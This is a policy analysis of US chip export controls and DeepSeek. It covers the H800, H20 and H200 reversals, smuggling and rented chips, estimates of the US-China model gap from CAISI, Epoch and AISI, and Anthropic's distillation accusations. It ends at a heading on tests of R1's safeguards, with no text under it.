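The Biden administration's first rules, issued in October 2022, restricted chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast. This flaw allowed Nvidia to make and sell the H800, a fast chip with slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes the rule for relying too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also faults officials for underestimating how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

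According to RAND, the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. The 2023 rules stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains, and extended the controls on chipmaking equipment. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which it could have bought legally in the year between the two sets of rules.

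A similar delay followed in 2024. Reports appeared in July of a plan to ban exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but the ban came only in December. RAND thinks China used the interval to stockpile enough memory to keep its own chip production going for a while.

### Why Amodei thought R1 strengthened the case for controls

The same week that R1 shook the stock market, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argues that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies put the savings into better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If engineers then find a way to halve the cost, a developer could build the 40% model for $5 million. In practice, it keeps spending $10 million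 and gets a better model, because a more capable system is worth so much.

Greater efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips either. If everyone gets a tenfold improvement, then on the same pattern the developer with $100 million moves from 60% to 80% and the one with $10 million moves from 40% to 60%, so the richer one is still ahead. Amodei thought V3 roughly fitted the usual fall in costs, which he guessed was about fourfold a year. He found it unusual that a Chinese company had got there first.

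Amodei also denied that DeepSeek was short of chips by the standards of early 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had reported that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Hopper chips. Amodei could not confirm the number. If it was right, the chips had cost about $1 billion, and the major American developers had only two or three times as many. The stock included different Hopper models. DeepSeek had probably received its H800s before the 2023 ban, and H20s were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. RAND also describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that DeepSeek acquired before there were any controls.

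Amodei took this mixture as a sign that the controls worked, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. He said the controls were designed to keep China from getting millions of chips, the number he thought necessary for AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, not to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He argued that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He expected AI that capable in 2026 or 2027. If China had millions of chips by then, he thought, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of it to military uses. If China didn't have the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

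Amodei's argument is about who leads. It is less reassuring to someone who fears that AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability. As training gets cheaper, every developer will eventually reach that level, however few chips it has, so export controls can only delay this.

### Repairing the controls, and a lead of one to two years

Lin and Heim, writing for RAND a week later, wanted better rules more than harsher ones. They asked the government to respond faster when companies designed chips around a limit, and to hire people who understood hardware. Their most specific request was a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, which was on sale in China even though its memory was not sold there separately. That fast memory made the chip good at running reasoning models. They also pointed to a failure outside Nvidia's control, in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips,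 had made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip parts for Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

They gave three answers to the claim that scarcity had made DeepSeek inventive. American companies look for efficiency too, because every developer has a limited budget. A shortage of chips may encourage clever ideas, but it also leaves fewer chips for testing them. And if having little computing power produced better AI, small start-ups would lead the field. The second answer is harder to rebut than the third, which goes a little too far because scarcity could help a company with 50,000 chips without helping one with 50.

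Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios to estimate what tighter controls might achieve. In one, the US stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to foreign data centres and cracks down on distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the US does none of this, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster.

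The delay caused by a chip shortage can be roughly estimated. RAND reports that better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Anthropic cites an estimate that, if Washington tightened its controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A developer with one-eleventh of the computing power would need about three and a half halvings, or 28 months, before it could train the same model. At Amodei's faster rate, with efficiency improving fourfold a year, the wait is about 21 months. Both figures assume that the two sides know the same methods and that the follower's stock of chips doesn't grow, so the true delay would be shorter. A lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible if the elevenfold advantage is real and Chinese developers can't get round it.

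Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with DeepSeek for customers, every policy would weaken its Chinese competitors, and it needs large numbers of chips that Chinese companies would otherwise also bid for. Its two scenarios partly assume their conclusion, because each policy it favours appears only in the one that turns out well.

### The case for selling

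Nvidia, by contrast, has a financial interest in opposing the controls. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that rules issued in November 2026 could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027.

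Such estimates can overstate the loss to American industry. Colette Kress, who succeeded Huang on an interim basis, said that Nvidia's overall revenue would not suffer, because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company goes to another buyer, quite possibly an American AI developer. The commercial damage would come later, if supply caught up with demand and Chinese customers had by then settled on Huawei.

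The strategic argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that Chinese engineers will write software for them, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer demanding customers to help it improve. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. It also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that American imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

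Officials who favoured sales had diplomatic and commercial reasons as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business. The H200 arrangement also raised revenue through a 25% tariff. When asked in November 2026 about a delay in restricting a suspected smuggler, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

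### Two years of reversals

The government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, as RAND had urged, and three months later told Nvidia it could resume them. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal as quiet.

After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. This was a larger step than the previous one, because the H200 is far better at training than the H20. In January 2026 the government began considering licences case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

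Washington approved ten buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten had that allowance, the United States had licensed up to a million H200s, close to the scale Amodei had wanted the controls to prevent.

Few H200s reached the mainland, because Beijing did not want them there. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, on the condition that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong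 awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Divided among 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold or the figure is too high.

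Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This supports the strategic argument for selling, since Beijing evidently thought imports would hurt its own chipmakers. But it also made the policy unlikely to work, because America cannot make China dependent on chips that China refuses to import.

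On 17 November 2026 Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The day before Kress spoke, the government had moved to close a different gap in its rules. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese developer could rent banned chips in Malaysia without importing any. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,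 Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. American policy at the end of 2026 was therefore stricter than at any time since R1's release, but the government had changed direction on the H20 and the H200 within twenty months and could do so again.

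### How short of chips DeepSeek was

RAND quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "the embargo on high-end chips" is the company's main constraint. This is good evidence because a Chinese founder who wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to call them useless. Nearly two years after R1, Shan and Patel (2026) still wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

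The weights of V4, from April 2026, contain a more direct clue about the chips used to train it. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that arrangement survive in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, Will DePue searched for the hardware that would reproduce these traces. V3 matched Hopper chips, as DeepSeek had said. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company is known to have had a licence to import. DePue's method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models he tested whose developers had disclosed it.

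The fingerprint shows which chips DeepSeek used to start training the model, but it is only an inference that DeepSeek used the same kind for the rest. The fingerprint can't show where the chips were. If DeepSeek rented them abroad before November 2026, it may not have broken any American law.

DePue estimates that training V4-Pro, the larger version, took about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s for V3. The newer chips are considerably faster, so computing power grew, but the number of chips in DeepSeek's main training run had barely changed in sixteen months. This is consistent with DeepSeek being able to get thousands of banned chips but not hundreds of thousands, and also with it simply choosing to use few chips.

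### Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia

By 2026 V4 could run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and at the end of September DeepSeek published software that makes its models work better on them. But running a model is easier than training one. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training.

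There has been some progress on training too. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, the later and much smaller stage of training, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, traced the claim to the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in local chips doing well. The real test would be V5, which DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei chips, according to a Chinese financial newspaper cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reported that DeepSeek aims to train it on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

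The controls probably sped up DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei chips, since its engineers would have had much less reason to do it if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. But Huawei also has to make enough chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could grow quickly and still fall further behind because Nvidia's is growing faster. These percentages understate what Chinese developers can use, since they leave out stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips.

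### Smuggling and renting

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Megaspeed may be a larger case. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. Neither case has been proved in court.

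Amodei's claim that nobody could easily hide $10 billion of trade mostly holds up. DePue puts the cost of a Blackwell chip at about $70,000. At that price, the Supermicro servers would be roughly 36,000 chips, and all of Megaspeed's purchases about 170,000. Even if all of them had gone to China, the total would be far short of a million, and investigators eventually noticed both companies. But Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the new licensing rules came only in late 2026, a long delay in this field.

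Renting chips abroad was a more serious gap in the controls than smuggling. Amodei had argued that a million chips would be physically difficult to smuggle, but Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia without bringing them into China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. Whether the November 2026 rule stops this will depend on how well data centres check who their customers are and how "significant" use is interpreted.

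### Amodei's forecast at the end of 2026

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 his company wrote that such AI "may be close at hand" and that it expected transformative systems to have arrived by 2028, so its timetable seems to have slipped a little.

He was right that DeepSeek would still want American chips, and probably right that the difference in computing power would grow. There is no good evidence that Chinese developers have obtained millions of advanced chips. He was wrong, at least so far, about how soon the difference in computing power would matter. In January 2025 he said that several companies could build good reasoning models, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Sixteen months later, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more and blamed rented chips, smuggling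 and distillation for keeping it that short.

He also wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. In 2026 Washington relaxed the controls, but Beijing turned most of the chips away. China's shortage in late 2026 is therefore due partly to its own choice and partly to American policy.

R1 mostly tested the flawed rules of 2022, because DeepSeek trained its 2025 models on chips that were legal when it bought them, or that it could have bought legally. The claim that R1 proved the controls a failure is therefore also weak. V4 is the better test, and its result is mixed. DeepSeek obtained chips that the controls were supposed to deny it, but apparently not many, and three and a half years after the first rules it still had no Chinese chips that could replace them for training. The controls seem to have delayed DeepSeek somewhat, but nobody can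 say by how much without knowing what it would have built with as many chips as it wanted.

### More room for caution, or less hope of an agreement

Some people who want AI development to slow down support chip controls because they slow the follower. This reduces q1 in the break-even calculation and gives a careful leader more time before the follower catches up. A leader working at half speed uses up a six-month lead in a year, but the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would last two to four years.

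Controls may help even if they hardly change the observable lead. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion adds 3.9 times as much to its progress as its own research does. If controls halved that research, the follower would drop back slightly, have more to learn from the leader, and settle about 6.8 months behind, a change few people would notice. But if the leader then stopped, the follower would need about 17 months to catch up instead of 12, because it closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. A short gap between public models is therefore weak evidence that controls have no effect.

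Anthropic adds that a close race makes companies release models with less testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. This is plausible, but a larger lead over China would allow companies to be more cautious without ensuring that they are. An American company that is two years ahead of China may still be only two weeks ahead of another American company, and chip controls do not reduce the competition between them.

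The main objection to the controls is that they make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. A country that believes it is being kept in second place has little reason to sign a treaty that would fix it there, and may suspect that safety is a pretext. Controls also push China to make its own chips, which would take away America's influence over how many China has. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks go best when the United States has a large lead because it can then offer China more in return for cooperation, but it gives no example. The weaker side in a negotiation sometimes makes concessions, but it may also wait until it is stronger.

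The H200 arrangement is the nearest thing to a test of whether the United States could trade chip controls for safety commitments. Washington and Beijing negotiated it, which shows that the controls can be used in bargaining. But its conditions concerned tariffs and security, not how Chinese developers test their models, and Beijing then refused most of the chips. An American offer to relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments might have gone better or worse. A government that only wants a longer lead has a reason never to make such an offer, but one that wants an agreement has a reason to try early, because the offer will be worth less each year if Huawei's chips improve.

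## How far behind American models DeepSeek was

Before R1, many Americans who followed AI thought China was years behind. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. The models were already closer than that. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model. On this index the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by more than 14 months.

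R1 was about four months behind American models, the shortest gap in Epoch's series. It scored 139, slightly above OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (137) and below its o1 from that December (143). Officials revised their estimates, and David Sacks said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind.

Amodei expected America's advantage in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. But *Anthropic CEO*, a reply to him on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that Chinese open models had caught up and might soon lead.

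For the rest of 2025, Amodei's view held up better. DeepSeek's last model of the year, V3.2, scored 145 in December, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, so DeepSeek had fallen from about four months behind American models to about eight. It had also lost its lead among Chinese developers for a time. In November, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet.

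### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the surprise at R1 came from a cost figure that DeepSeek had published a month earlier, with V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. That total covers only V3's final training run, not research, trial runs, failed runs, salaries or the purchase of the chips. It also leaves out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which Amodei thought was "probably very cheap".

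The number of hours is believable. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens need about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would average 330 trillion calculations a second, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed, which is normal for a large training run. Outsiders can check the number of parameters in the published weights but, as Amodei pointed out, they have only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

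The reported cost of V3's training run misled people because they compared it with the budgets of whole companies. If DeepSeek had the 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis reported, its hardware cost about 180 times as much as the V3 run. American training runs were also cheaper than many people assumed. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. By that estimate, V3's run was perhaps five to nine times cheaper than Sonnet's, not hundreds of times.

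### Amodei's calculation

Amodei argued that even this saving was no more than anyone should have expected:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were about a year old, so an equally good model should now cost a quarter as much.
2. V3 was not equally good. Amodei judged it about twofold weaker, meaning that half the computing power would have been enough to match it. This halves the expected cost again.
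3. Four times two is eight, so a model like V3 should cost about an eighth of what the American ones had.

If Sonnet cost $45 million, the trend predicts an eighth of that, $5.6 million, which is what V3 cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost more than the trend predicts. This is why Amodei called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

The result depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. RAND estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the expected saving is only about 5.7-fold, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $32 million. Amodei declined to give the exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it did.

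He also expressed the gap in time. At the end of January 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, about two months earlier, so V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek, and some of the tests he relied on were Anthropic's own. *Anthropic CEO* also criticizes his comparison. The Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was the improved version of October 2024, not the June original, and losing to a model released two months before V3 doesn't show a lag of seven to ten months. Epoch's scores partly support this objection. The March 2025 update of V3 has 137, the October Sonnet 134 and the June Sonnet 130, though the update was better than the original V3. Amodei had warned that averages like these hide large differences between models, and coding was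 one of Claude's strengths.

R1 was closer to the frontier than V3 because reasoning models were still new, so its position was unlikely to last. OpenAI had released the first ones only in September 2024, and every company was still spending so little on the new kind of training that DeepSeek could afford it as easily as Google could. According to Amodei, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains at that stage.

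### How CAISI measured V4 Pro

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) instead found that V4 Pro was similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. In September 2025, CAISI had also found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones.

CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students. Someone who solves hard questions deserves more credit than someone who solves the same number of easy ones, but nobody knows for certain beforehand which questions are hard. The method estimates both things together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the question is

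p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Trend lines through each country's leading models convert these differences into a lag in months.

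The overall score hides a striking pattern in the separate tests:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
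| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro did nearly as well as the American models on famous public tests but much worse on tests whose questions were not public. One possible reason is that its training data included public questions and answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro was also weak at the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from a public training site. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

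CAISI also compared the cost of using the models, though not of training them. It looked for an American model that was neither clearly worse than V4 Pro nor much more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with 749 points. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. That advantage is much smaller than the headlines of January 2025 suggested.

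In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question the statistical method because AI benchmark data often look quite different from human test results. An examination board may have thousands of students and 50 questions, while CAISI had 35 models and far more questions. Its method also gives each model a single ability score, although V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in hacking. The eight-month gap is therefore an average across five fields, and weighting them differently would change it.

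### Other estimates, up to autumn 2026

Most other measurements from 2026 put Chinese models somewhat closer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared open models with closed ones, which their developers do not release for download. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, V4 Pro came between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks with many steps.

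By the summer of 2026, other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scores 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that Schmidt founded. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap is equivalent to about four months of progress.

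Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have been eight points and four months behind closed ones on average. At 14 points a year, however, an eight-point gap would equal seven months. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or the two measures may differ because it advances in uneven jumps.

| Date | Estimate by | Models compared | Gap |
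|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, reported by Clark | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models of equal ability | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |

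Estimates from autumn 2026 differ. In September, Tom's Hardware reported a Mozilla estimate that China's open-weight models were four months behind (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported that export controls and an American crackdown on distillation might widen the lag to as much as nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

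Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but the larger problem is that percentages are a poor measure of time. When the leading models already answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a rival can be many months behind and still score almost the same.

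Kimi K3 shows how much the gap depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Someone worried about catastrophe should care more about a gap in hacking ability than about one in school mathematics.

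A leader that slows down risks losing to its closest rival, which for most of the second half of 2026 was either another American company or a Chinese company other than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's distance behind the leader is therefore also an imperfect measure of that risk.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates compare released models, but a race to build dangerous AI depends on what each company has internally. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it the following April. The released version scores 147 on Epoch's index, about seven points above R1, which is roughly six months of progress. So when R1 looked about four months behind the best released models, OpenAI was already showing results from a considerably better one. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so some of that difference may not have existed in January.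 Still, almost a year after the o3 announcement, DeepSeek's V3.2 had not clearly matched o3.

Sonnet and V3 show the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, two to five months after training it by Amodei's dates, whereas DeepSeek released V3 within weeks of training. The training runs were therefore seven to ten months apart, although the releases were only six months apart. Release dates generally understate the lead of a company that tests its models for longer. They can also overstate the American lead, since DeepSeek may hold back models of its own, and it released V4 sixteen months after V3.

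A rule that delays the release of each finished model for testing, while research continues, therefore mainly shortens the leader's public lead. The leader may lose customers without the rival getting any closer to building the most dangerous system first.

### What DeepSeek learned from American models

A rival may be close behind the leader because it does research nearly as fast or because it is good at copying. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

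| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, but its requests could have been disproportionately useful. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This produces examples for training a reasoning model, and DeepSeek had started R1's main training with only a few thousand of them. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The simple loop that produced R1-Zero works only for questions with checkable answers, but using a strong model as a judge can extend it to essays, plans and other work that no rule can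 score. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its models to avoid censored topics.

Anthropic says it traced these accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It gives no dates for the accounts' activity, so the accusation doesn't show that Claude helped to produce R1. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint that month to a committee of the House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers. DeepSeek's researchers had acknowledged only that answers from OpenAI's models had got into V3's training data unintentionally.

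Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers routinely apply to their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and the violation of terms of service. It also used the accusation to argue for export controls, saying that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips.

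More is known about the amount of copying than about its effect. According to SCSP, Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026. SCSP adds that it's impossible to tell from scores alone which gains came from Chinese engineering and which came from distillation. The originality of DeepSeek's published methods impressed Amodei, who credited the company with real advances in efficiency.

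Kimi K3 rivalled American models on many general tests but did badly at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That could be because American models refuse many requests for attack code, so a company that trains on their answers gets few good examples of it. But a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in hacking could also explain the results.

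### Whether a follower would slow down too

If Chinese companies get much of their progress from American models, an American pause would also slow them as they caught up, as in Gan's model. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax presumably expected to learn more from the new model than from the previous one.

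Events in November 2026 weakly support the idea that followers depend on leaders. After OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The evidence is weak because the sources were anonymous and new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

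Moonshot, by contrast, began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. One company's restraint therefore does little to slow a follower that can learn from another. If Anthropic alone paused, Moonshot could still copy OpenAI, Google and Meta, but it would have nobody ahead to learn from if all the American leaders paused.

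DeepSeek's dependence on American models is less certain than Moonshot's or MiniMax's. Its known share of the copying was small, and nobody has reported that the new safeguards delayed it. If DeepSeek does most of its own research, an American pause would slow it less than it would slow its Chinese competitors.

Tracking Chinese models' scores after American companies block access would give better evidence. In Gan's example, diffusion adds 3.9 times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does. A follower that normally keeps up with a frontier rising 14 points a year would gain only about three points a year from its own research. If Chinese models still gained close to 14 points in the year after a thorough block, Chinese companies' own research would have to be much stronger than Gan assumes. Even if Gan is right, the gain should fall between three and 14 points, because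 a block on distillation would still let Chinese companies learn from published papers, leaks and hired engineers. Researchers would also need to separate companies that lost access to chips from those that lost access only to American models.

A second test would be to see how followers fare when a release is delayed. If an American leader kept its best model private for six months while its competitors had nothing as good, nobody could distill it. Followers that depend on copying should then stall near the level of the best public model, while those with strong research should pass it. If they did stall, holding back a model would slow them without slowing the leader's research. The leader would have more time to prevent an accident in its own laboratory, though the delay itself would not make the public safer from one.

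## What independent tests of R1's safeguards found

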